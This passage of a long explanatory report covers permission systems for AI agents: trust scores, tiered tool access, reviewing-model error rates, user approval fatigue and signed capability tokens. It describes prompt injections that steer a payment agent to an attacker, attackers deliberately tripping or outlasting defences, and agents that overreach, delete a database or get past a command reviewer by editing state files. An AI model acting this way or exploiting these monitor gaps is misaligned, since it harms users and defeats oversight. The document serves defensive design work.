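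Combining the scopes lets the client keep the permissions it needs for other calls, but each step-up produces a broader token than the last, and the procedure never removes a scope. In this example, the new scope would cover every payment above 120 euros until the token expired. It is more like a session grant than approval of one bill, so the bank would have to enforce the payee and the amount separately.

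WorkOS points out that a server can use the step-up to demand a wider scope, but not fresh evidence that the user is present. If the user granted an administrator scope three hours ago, the agent can still delete a production database without triggering a challenge. Another internet standard, RFC 9470, lets a server require a recent sign-in, but MCP had not adopted it when WorkOS wrote in September 2026. WorkOS sells a product for this purpose, but readers can check the omission in the specification.

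### Just-in-time credentials

A just-in-time credential, such as AgentCap's payment token, is issued only when the agent needs it and expires soon afterwards. The main argument for such credentials is that they reduce the agent's standing authority. For example, an agent may open forty emails to find one invoice. If it has no payment rights while it reads them, it would have to pass the check for a new grant before it could follow an instruction in any of them to make a payment. Similarly, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database could not have used an expired token to do so.

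The main argument against runtime grants is that the request may result from an injection. The stranger's email can tell the agent to ask for a higher limit or a new payee, and can supply a plausible reason, such as a change of bank. The system cannot reject every request that originates in outside text, because the agent sometimes has to follow outside instructions to finish the user's task. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails the user a login code and tells the agent to enter it on a confirmation page.

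Runtime grants therefore help only if whoever decides can judge the request better than the agent can. They are also safer with a limit set in advance on what can be granted, because it reduces the damage a wrong approval can do. For the invoice agent, the rules might let the user approve larger payments to saved payees during a task but allow new payees to be added only in the bank's own app.

Removing an agent's permissions is less risky than adding to them. If the agent asks to give up its payment rights, the runtime can remove them at once, because the worst likely result is an unpaid bill. If it asks for more permissions, an attacker may be behind the request. The runtime can therefore narrow permissions automatically, but someone or something the agent doesn't control must separately decide whether to widen them. This rule works even when nobody knows whether the agent has been misled.

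### Taking authority away

In the simplest cases, an agent loses a permission without anyone suspecting an attack. A grant ends after a set time, after a set number of uses or when the task finishes. Revocation cancels it earlier, perhaps because the user has changed her mind. It affects only later calls, so it cannot bring back 135 euros that the bank has already sent. A revocation must also stay in effect after a restart. When Agent libOS creates a copy of an agent from a saved state, it leaves out any grants revoked since the save. Otherwise the copy would regain permissions that the original had lost.

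AgentCap also withdraws authority automatically, using a trust score between 0 and 1 for each agent. By default the score starts at 0.8 and changes after each outcome:

```
normal outcome:      new score = score + 0.01 × (1 − score)
anomalous outcome:   new score = score × 0.7
```

Anomalies include calls that AgentCap refuses and completed calls that the surrounding software labels as suspicious. Three in a row have the following effects under the default settings and the sample payment grant, which requires a score of at least 0.8:

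| Anomalies | Score | Authority lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | None |
| 1 | 0.560 | The agent can no longer obtain a new payment token |
| 2 | 0.392 | AgentCap revokes its authority to write, which includes payments |
| 3 | 0.274 | AgentCap revokes everything and sandboxes the agent |

After the first anomaly, the agent keeps any payment token it already holds, but that token lasts only thirty seconds. The score recovers much more slowly than it falls. By the formula above, an agent at 0.560 needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to get back to 0.8.

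*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts tools into five risk tiers: reading, writing, executing programs, using the network and destructive operations. An agent normally has access to all five. Each suspected attack lowers the highest permitted tier by one, so the agent loses destructive tools first, then network access, then execution and finally writing. After a set number of safe actions in a row, for example five, it regains one tier.

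SafeHarness lowers the tier when a second language model judges a proposed call unsafe. If that model also concludes that an injection caused the call, SafeHarness restores the environment to its last saved state. An ordinary refusal lowers the score in AgentCap but doesn't lower the tier in SafeHarness. SafeHarness does count refusals towards a violation rate over the last twenty actions, and a rate above 30% sends every later call to the second model for review.

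The two systems would also treat the invoice agent's payment tool differently. AgentCap lets a policy author set a required trust score for each permission, so paying can require a higher score than reading a balance. SafeHarness removes whole tiers of tools, so someone has to decide which tier payments belong in. If payments count as destructive, the agent loses the payment tool after the first suspected attack but can still read mail, whereas it can keep paying until the fourth suspected attack if they count as writing.

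Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks, both without attacks and under five kinds of attack. With one DeepSeek model working alone, SafeHarness reduced the share of completed tasks by one percentage point. When a second agent criticised each action, completion fell from 86.5% to 77.9%, but the share of attacked tasks completed safely rose from 48.1% to 59.4%. These figures cover the whole system, including its input filters, so they don't isolate the effect of lowering the tier. The tests used simulated tools and did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

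### False alarms and deliberate triggering

AgentCap treats refusals as anomalies, so an honest agent can lose authority because of a mistake in the policy. A single injection can also lead to a series of refusals, each of which lowers the agent's score. Suppose the agent follows the stranger's email once. AgentCap refuses the payment because the account number came from an untrusted source, and the score falls to 0.560. The agent then proposes the correct payment to the electricity company. AgentCap refuses this too, because the score is now below 0.8, and the refusal lowers it to 0.392. If the agent tries the correct payment again, it ends up in the sandbox, even though two of the three anomalies were attempts to do the job properly.

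Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings for the trust score. AgentCap sandboxed the agent after one to ten anomalies and authorised the legitimate request in every trial. But one setting started the agent at a score of 0.6, so the legitimate request cannot have required the 0.8 that the sample payment grant does. The sweep therefore probably missed the spiral, which a designer could avoid by not counting refusals caused by the low score itself.

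An attacker can also trigger these defences on purpose. To stop a company from paying its bills, an attacker only has to plant text that leads its agent to attempt three forbidden payments. AgentCap blocks all three and then sandboxes the agent, so the bills go unpaid. Against SafeHarness, the attacker would want the second model to detect the injection, so a crude injection might work better than a subtle one. SafeHarness could then discard legitimate work when it restores the last saved state.

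A patient attacker instead tries to get lost authority back. SafeHarness returns a tier after a few safe actions, and AgentCap raises the score after every normal outcome, so both widen an agent's authority without a separate decision. If SafeHarness lowered the tier without restoring an earlier state, the planted text may still be in the agent's context, and it could include an instruction to read five harmless emails and then try again. Requiring a person to restore the lost authority would prevent this, but the attacker could then keep the agent from working until somebody responded.

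## Do users, standing rules or a reviewing model decide permissions better?

When an agent requests more authority, the safety of the decision depends on the judgement of whoever makes it. The user can answer each request as it comes, or write standing rules that cover many requests in advance. A second language model can also review the agent's calls in the user's place. Michael and Roesner (2026) found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that commercial agents often make users choose between repeated prompts and opaque review by a model.

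### One simulated day, three designs

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared users, standing rules and a reviewing model on the same tasks. The analysis covers 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 scripted actions, with no attacker involved. The user's goals for the day required 11 of the actions, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach. They included attempts to buy 12-dollar travel insurance, delete an old timesheet and read the user's private messages.

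One group of participants approved or denied every action. Another group worked with a reviewing model, which had judged each action beforehand from the task and a neutral description. The model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, but it could not block any. A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

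| | Approval of every action | Reviewing model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the reviewing model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group. The rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40%, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

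### Why the rules let more through

The 35 participants mostly used the rules to postpone the decision. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore explicitly approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

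Choosing "ask" was often sensible because the categories were broad. A rule allowing all spending would have permitted the insurance as well as the ride, and a rule against all spending would have blocked both. The "never" rules blocked 11 required actions. In the private-data category, however, "never" would have blocked no required actions, because both of the day's private-data actions were overreach. Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" for that category, but they could not have known what the actions would be when they set the rule.

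People with standing rules approved more of the prompts they did see, which is harder to explain. For example, they approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages (74%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) among people who decided on everything. Anyone who had chosen "never" for private data saw no such prompt, so those who did see one may have been more permissive. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the 133 approvals are 54% of all 245 overreach actions, including those that never reached a prompt, which is still well above 40%. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already taken precautions, but Yan did not test this.

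Participants' earlier answers did not predict their behaviour well either. Before the day began, everyone said how they would want an assistant to handle eight similar actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the overreach prompts matched an action for which the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. People in all three groups reported feeling very much in control, so feeling in control did not mean better protection.

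The day was scripted and nobody spent real money, so participants lost nothing by approving an unwanted purchase. Some of the overreach was also mild. All 31 people in the standing-rules group who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and many real users would welcome that call. Recruitment also weakened the comparison, because Yan first assigned people at random and then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone. Among the original recruits, the gap between standing rules and approval of every action was 25.0 points, but only 16 of them were in the standing-rules group.

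The experiment is therefore better evidence against broad rules that postpone decisions than against standing rules in general. A rule naming one payee and one amount, like those for the electricity bill, leaves much less to decide later. Yan suggests that software could propose such rules. After several approvals for the same recipient, it might offer to allow that recipient while still asking about new ones.

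### Matching tools to plain-language rules

A rule against deleting things works only if software can identify which tools delete things. Yan built a proxy between an agent and its tools that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to sort each tool by its likely consequences, based on the tool's name, description and input format. The proxy then applies the strictest matching rule. Yan tested this separately. The participants' simulated day used fixed categories that a researcher had checked, so the model's mistakes could not have affected the comparison above.

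Three people labelled 120 tools, including many ambiguous or high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The model identified the main action correctly for 90% of these, but its full set of action labels matched the human labels for only 69%. Simple keyword matching did worse, getting the main action right for 78% of all 120 tools and the full set for 43%.

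Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category and stopped 4% of those that did not. Referring the model's least confident answers to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The gain was small because the model was often confident when it was wrong. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels on different runs.

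The model classifies each tool rather than each call, so harmless and destructive shell commands get the same classification. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions, and concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

### Approval fatigue

Approving every action gave the best protection in Yan's experiment, but participants had only 18 decisions to make, while a coding agent can ask for hundreds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%.

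A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern safe commands. If 3% of prompts deserved refusal, a 97% approval rate could be right. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when they look closely. But Anthropic found that 62% of users had avoided prompts by either turning off the permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

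Anthropic also reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. When Anthropic gave the same commands to its reviewing model, the model blocked 937 of them (89%).

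Fatigue explains some of the testers' poor performance. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. But 17% is already very low, so fatigue doesn't explain most of the failure. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in the test environment could do real harm.

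Developers describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (the categories overlapped). A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee called reading and approving each request "exhausting", and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

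Three-quarters of people in the survey also said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This may protect them against an obvious deletion, but it would help less against a harmful request that looks routine, such as a payment with one wrong account number. Salerno and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and social media, and they measured what people say they do. The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment measures what people did, although in an artificial setting.

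### How auto mode reviews a call

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions instead of the user. According to Soldani, it became the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. A project's settings file cannot turn it on, so an attacker who edits that file cannot use auto mode to remove a user's approval prompts.

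Most calls never reach the reviewing model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the software first allows tools that only read or search, and anything covered by the user's own narrow rules. It ignores rules that would permit almost anything, such as one allowing any Python program. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because developers can check and reverse them with version control. The reviewing model gets the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

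The review has two steps. The model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the call, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the call again, reasoning step by step, and the second decision is final. Anthropic tells the model to treat anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise a mass deletion on a shared server. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

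The reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the review towards approving a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls because they can contain planted instructions. If a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to a website, the reviewing model never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user did not ask for the upload. A separate scanner checks tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

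Discarding the tool results also prevents auto mode's reviewing model from identifying where a value came from, which is the information AgentCap's provenance check uses. If the reviewing model had to judge the invoice payment, it would receive the user's request to pay the electricity bill and a payment call with an account number, but none of the emails. Unless the user had mentioned the number, the model could not distinguish the electricity company's account from the stranger's.

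### The reviewer's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the quick check and for the complete two-step review.

| | False alarms among 10,000 ordinary calls | Misses among 52 real overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 52 overeager actions came from Anthropic employees' own sessions, in which the agent had tried to do more than they wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes)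 does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

Employees had refused some of those 52 actions, so the set includes dangers that an attentive person caught. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The paid testers in its comparison mostly did not review every action carefully.

The August announcement contains newer figures, but for different tests. The reviewing model missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the testers' experiment. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The model's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so the improvement is less likely to be limited to known cases. The announcement includes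 no new false-alarm rate or results for the overeager actions.

Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to try 720 prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode. None succeeded. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode off, so the reviewing model had almost nothing to stop. Willison would like more independent confirmation.

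Data from real use also favour auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were working on.

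All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and had a reason to show that auto mode was safe enough to become the default. Outside firms ran some of the tests, but Anthropic commissioned them and chose what to publish. The announcement still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When the request is ambiguous

Independent researchers have found a much higher error rate on harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode with 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the limits were not. A request might leave unclear which resources the agent could change, how far the effects could spread or how much risk the user would accept. The agent proposed 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of those it should have stopped.

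Part of the problem was that the reviewing model never checks edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. In tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files and resources, auto mode missed 92.9% of the harmful actions. Leaving these edits unchecked is a failure of complete mediation, since a check on shell commands cannot control an agent that can do the same thing another way.

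Even among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewing model missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues built the test to be difficult, and they say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% because the workload was different. They ran the test in the spring, before Anthropic's improvements with Apollo.

Auto mode also depends heavily on the user's words. *Ajar* (2026), an independent test of several agent defences, reports that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the user's input contained the instruction to make the call. This fits a design in which the user's messages establish what the agent may do. But a hostile email pasted into a request could mislead the reviewing model, just as it could mislead a model that writes policies. Since August, Anthropic has described a category of "hard denies", including sending secrets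 to outsiders, which the model should refuse even when the user asks.

### Predicting the user's answer

A reviewing model can also try to learn how a particular user would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with different tools. Some requests included data the task did not need.

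The participants overshared data more often than they withheld too much, and none gave the right permissions for every item. When they wrongly believed that data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. They were more careful with sensitive data, and withheld their social security number in 46% of cases, sometimes when the task required it.

Wu and colleagues then built a predictor from OpenAI's o3-mini model. It uses the person's earlier decisions, some personal details and recommendations based on people who had answered similarly. It matched the user's answer 85.1% of the time. Always predicting yes would have been right 69% of the time, because users had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data. Without the user's past decisions, the predictor scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting yes. Adding the user's earlier decisions on one to four tasks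 raised its score by 10.8 points.

The predictor also granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused. When Wu and colleagues accepted only its most confident answers, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the predictor then covered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. They also excluded every "ask me next time" answer, so the test covered only cases in which the user had already made up her mind.

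Even a perfect predictor of a user's decisions would repeat her mistakes. If she tends to share data that a tool doesn't need, the predictor will learn to do the same. Salerno and colleagues raise a similar concern, that software may wrongly treat a tired user's approvals as a lasting preference.

Some decisions need information that only the user has. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email asking an agent for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and only the user knows which. The paper compares six permission assistants, with varying degrees of user involvement, in three scenarios. Input from the user could make the agent much safer, and help from a model could reduce the effort of deciding, but no design was best in every case. The "users" were three kinds of simulated responder, so the results depend on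 how closely these resemble real people. The simulated behaviours included permission fatigue, and the paper concludes that designers have to allow for it.

### Why the results seem to conflict

People blocked 60% of the unwanted actions in one experiment and 14% in another. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the dangerous actions in one test and 81% in another. Different people took part in the studies, and they judged different things.

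| Study | Who or what decided | Cases | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | People approving every action | 7 unrequested actions among 18 | Allowing an unrequested action | 40% |
| Anthropic, August | Paid testers | One dangerous command among routine prompts | Allowing the dangerous command | 86% |
| Anthropic, August | Auto mode | The same dangerous commands | Allowing the dangerous command | 11% |
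| Anthropic, March | Auto mode | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | Allowing an overeager action | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Auto mode | 253 actions following ambiguous requests | Allowing an action beyond the user's authorisation | 81% |
| Wu and colleagues | Predictor | Data requests with a firm answer from the user | Giving a different answer from the user | 15% |

Yan's participants refused far more than Anthropic's testers did, although buying travel insurance is much less serious than running a dangerous command. The difference is probably due to how the tests were designed. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were unwanted, so participants soon had reason to pay attention, whereas a tester might see dozens of harmless prompts before the single bad one. Yan also described each action in a plain sentence and told participants that their job was to supervise,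 while the testers had to interpret commands and had coding work to do. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each matters.

The findings on people and models also conflict less than they seem to. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model identified all seven overreach actions but could only refer them to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport. Auto mode can block a call itself, so a user's inattention does less damage.

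Asking people to check what auto mode allows would have helped little in Anthropic's experiment, since the testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

Auto mode's results depend mainly on how clear the danger is. It performs well when the command itself looks dangerous, and badly when whether it is dangerous depends on what the user meant. Its false alarms matter too, because dangerous calls are rare in ordinary work. If ten calls in 10,000 were dangerous, auto mode would block about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones, at the error rates of March 2026. If it asked the user about every block, she would usually find nothing wrong and might start approving calls by habit. Letting the agent look for a safer method first avoids many of those interruptions.

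Standing rules did work in Yan's experiment when participants used them to make a decision. "Never" rules blocked every overreach action they covered, without a prompt. Such rules suit limits that people would keep for any task, and many developers already have limits like these. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of full administrator rights.

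For the invoice agent, the user could therefore forbid new payees and let a reviewing model decide on routine calls that no rule covers. She would approve a payment herself only when it exceeded the limit, as the 135-euro bill does. She can check the payment against the invoice, and one prompt a month is unlikely to tire her.

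## What is a capability token, and how is it checked?

A capability token records a permission in a form its holder can present but cannot forge. AgentCap's policy engine issues a token for each call it permits, and the enforcement point checks the token when the call arrives.

### A token for the electricity bill

AgentCap encodes its tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format for signed lists of fields. A token for the 120-euro payment might contain the following:

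| Field | Value | Misuse it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 7f3a | None directly, but the enforcement point needs it to count uses and to cancel this one token |
| Holder | The invoice agent | Another agent makes the payment |
| Session | 5512 | The agent keeps the token for a later conversation |
| Action | Pay | The agent adds a payee or changes a limit |
| Resource | The user's current account | The money comes out of her savings |
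| Recipient | The electricity company's account number | The money goes to the stranger |
| Maximum amount | 120 euros | The agent overpays |
| Expiry | 14:00:30, thirty seconds after issue | Someone uses a forgotten token next month |
| Number of uses | 1 | The agent pays the same bill five times |

A maximum is slightly looser than an exact amount, because a misled agent could pay 1 euro, which would use up the token's only call and leave the bill unpaid.

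Suresh and Gao define 13 fields for AgentCap's tokens. They include the agent's declared purpose, its trust score at the time and a reference to the audit record, but not the recipient or the amount. AgentCap checks the recipient before it issues the token. Afterwards, the enforcement point (which Suresh and Gao call the gateway) checks only that the call matches the token's action and resource. In their sample policy, the resource covers every transfer from the account, so the token alone would also allow a payment to the stranger.

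The wrapper, which passes the agent's calls to AgentCap, has to prevent the switch by sending the gateway the same arguments that the policy engine checked. Suresh and Gao list the wrapper as trusted, so this isn't a flaw under their assumptions. But a token that contained the recipient and amount, or a hash of all the arguments, would let the gateway catch a substitution by itself.

### What the signature proves

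AgentCap's policy engine signs each token with Ed25519, a signature scheme that uses a pair of keys. The engine keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and the gateway has the public key, which can only check them. If anyone changes 120 euros to 1,200 in a token, the signature no longer matches. An attacker who copied everything stored at the gateway still couldn't issue a token, although one who controlled the gateway could skip the checks.

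A valid signature shows that someone with the engine's private key signed exactly these fields. It doesn't show that the presenter is the agent named in the holder field, that the engine was right to issue the token, or that the payment hasn't already happened. An ordinary signed JWT also encodes its fields without encrypting them, so anyone who obtains the token can read the account number.

### Issuing the token

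AgentCap's engine issues a token only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent is not in the sandbox.
2. The policy's catalog contains the permission that the agent is asking for.
3. Every protected argument, such as the recipient, has support from a trusted source.
4. The policy allows this permission for the purpose the agent declares, for example `pay_bill`.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
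6. The agent already holds valid tokens, in the same session, for every permission that this one requires.
7. The new token would not give the agent a combination of permissions that the policy forbids.

The third condition stops the payment to the stranger. The fourth would not stop it, because the model supplies the purpose, and a misled agent would also declare `pay_bill`. The declaration ties the token to one of the purposes the policy author approved for that permission, and Suresh and Gao don't treat it as evidence of good faith.

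An honest agent can fail the sixth condition because it is slow. The sample policy requires a valid token for reading the account balance. If that token expires while the model is generating its next step, the agent has to read the balance again before it can pay.

### Checking it at the gateway

When the call arrives, the gateway checks the token's signature and expiry time, whether it has been revoked, how many uses remain, which agent is presenting it, and whether its action and resource match the call. A gateway cut off from the rest of the system could still verify the signature and expiry using only the token, the engine's public key and a clock. It could also compare the token's action, recipient and amount with those in the call.

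A gateway can't count a token's uses by checking the token alone, because the token contains the number of uses it started with, and a copy doesn't change after a payment. If a bank runs two gateways that keep separate records, an attacker who sends a single-use token to both gets two payments, and both signatures are valid. The gateways need a shared record, and they have to check it and mark the token as used in one step, or two simultaneous requests could both find one use remaining. Revocation has the same problem, since nothing inside a token changes when the user cancels it.

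A short lifetime keeps the shared record small. The gateway can delete the token's entry after 14:00:30, because it would reject the token by then anyway. The gateway's clock has to be accurate, because if it runs two minutes slow, a thirty-second token lasts two and a half minutes.

Suresh and Gao measured these steps over 10,000 runs. The median time was 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 to verify one, about 0.15 milliseconds in all. The user would not notice this, because a language model typically takes seconds to choose its next call. If the engine and the gateway were in different data centres, most of the delay would come from the network connection between them.

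### Macaroons

An ordinary signed JWT is fixed once the issuer signs it. If the user's banking app holds a token for payments of up to 500 euros and the agent should get only 120 of that, the app has to request another token from the issuer. *Macaroons*, presented by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in 2014, describes tokens to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without going back to the issuer.

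The construction uses HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short value. Nobody can compute the right value without the key, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the value to the key. The bank picks a secret key K and an identifier, then builds a chain in which each result becomes the key for the next step:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = pay")
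s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 500")
```

The bank gives the app the identifier, the two restrictions and s2, but not K, s0 or s1. The app can now extend the chain without contacting the bank:

```
s3 = HMAC(s2, "recipient = ELECTRICITY")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "amount <= 120")
```

It passes the identifier, all four restrictions and s4 to the software that runs the agent. When a payment arrives, the bank uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares its own s4 with the one it received. It then checks that the payment meets every restriction, so the 500-euro limit no longer has any effect, and adding "amount <= 5000" would change nothing.

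Suppose the agent wants to drop the 120-euro limit. It would have to present the first three restrictions together with s3, but it only has s4. Because s3 is the key that produced s4, recovering s3 from s4 would mean reversing HMAC. The only other way to get s3 is to rebuild the chain from an earlier value, and the agent has none of those. Editing or reordering the restrictions fails for the same reason.

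This restricts only those who receive the narrower macaroon. The app still has s2, so it can still pay anyone up to 500 euros. Similarly, an agent that narrows its own macaroon but keeps a copy of the original can still do everything the original allows.

A restriction can also require confirmation from another service. Suppose the app wants an approval service to confirm that the user agreed to the payment. The app chooses a random key r and encrypts it twice, once for the approval service and once for the bank:

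```
for the service:  cId = Enc(A,  r and "user approved payment 7731")
for the bank:     vId = Enc(s4, r)
new signature:    s5  = HMAC(s4, vId and cId)
```

The app shares a key, A, with the approval service. The agent's runtime sends cId to the service, which decrypts it with A, checks with the user and returns a second, short-lived macaroon whose chain starts from r. The bank can recompute s4, so it can decrypt vId, recover r and verify the second macaroon without any relationship with the approval service. The agent has only s5, so it can't recover r to forge the approval. Before sending the two macaroons, the runtime hashes their signatures together so that another service that receives the approval can't reuse it elsewhere.

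López-Alt (2013) formally studied the design in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*. According to Birgisson and colleagues, the proofs showed that the encryption in these outside restrictions must also detect tampering.

Birgisson and colleagues call macaroons credentials rather than capabilities because possessing one is necessary but not sufficient for access. Its restrictions must also be met, and the service may make further checks. AgentCap's tokens are not capabilities in that strict sense either, since the gateway can refuse a token that the engine has revoked.

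### Who can narrow a token, and who can verify it

The bank can verify a macaroon because it knows K. The main weakness of the HMAC design is that anyone else who verifies the macaroon also needs K, and with K they could remove restrictions or create new macaroons. Birgisson and colleagues concede that the only real advantages of their macaroons over older systems based on public-key certificates are efficiency and ease of adoption.

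They also outline a public-key version, in which each holder signs the next restriction with a fresh key. Biscuit, an open-source token format, works similarly. The issuer signs the token's first block, which includes the public half of a one-time key pair, and gives the holder the private half. To add a restriction, the holder signs a new block with that private key, includes the public half of a new pair in the block, and passes on only the newest private key. Removing the last block would require the earlier private key, which the recipient never had.

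| | Ordinary signed JWT | Macaroon with HMAC | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can narrow it** | The issuer, by issuing another | Any holder | Any holder |
| **Who can verify it** | Anyone with the issuer's public key | A service that knows the secret key | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| **What narrowing takes** | A request to the issuer | One HMAC | A new key pair and a signature |

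Some JWTs use HMAC instead of a public-key signature, so only services that share the secret key can verify them. AgentCap builds on JWTs but also lets a holder pass narrower authority to another agent if the policy allows it. The holder signs a delegation for the same action on the same resource, with no more uses and no later expiry than its own token.

The public-key version looked slow in 2014. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, an RSA signature took 458, and generating an RSA key pair took 54,000, which limited one processor core to about 18 new pairs a second. Speed is now a weaker argument against the public-key version, because AgentCap's entire issuing step, including an Ed25519 signature, takes about a seventh as long as that RSA signature did, although the hardware surely differs.

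Macaroons also lack a standard, which Madden (2024) lists in slides for a talk as a reason not to use them. He describes the library that most people treat as the standard as "quirky, not widely liked". He also shows how to use standard OAuth and JWT fields, such as scope and expiry, as restrictions in a macaroon. For the invoice agent, a JWT is enough because the engine issues a new token for each call. Macaroons and Biscuit become more useful when a holder needs to pass on part of its authority, for example to another agent.

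### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The fields in the invoice token limit what it can do, but if the bank doesn't check who presents it, a thief can use it for anything it allows. A token that works for anyone who presents it is called a bearer token. In August 2025, attackers used stolen bearer tokens to take data from many companies at once.

Salesloft, a sales software company, owned Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that, according to the company, attackers got into the GitHub account where it kept source code sometime between March and June, and later took the customers' tokens from Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service.

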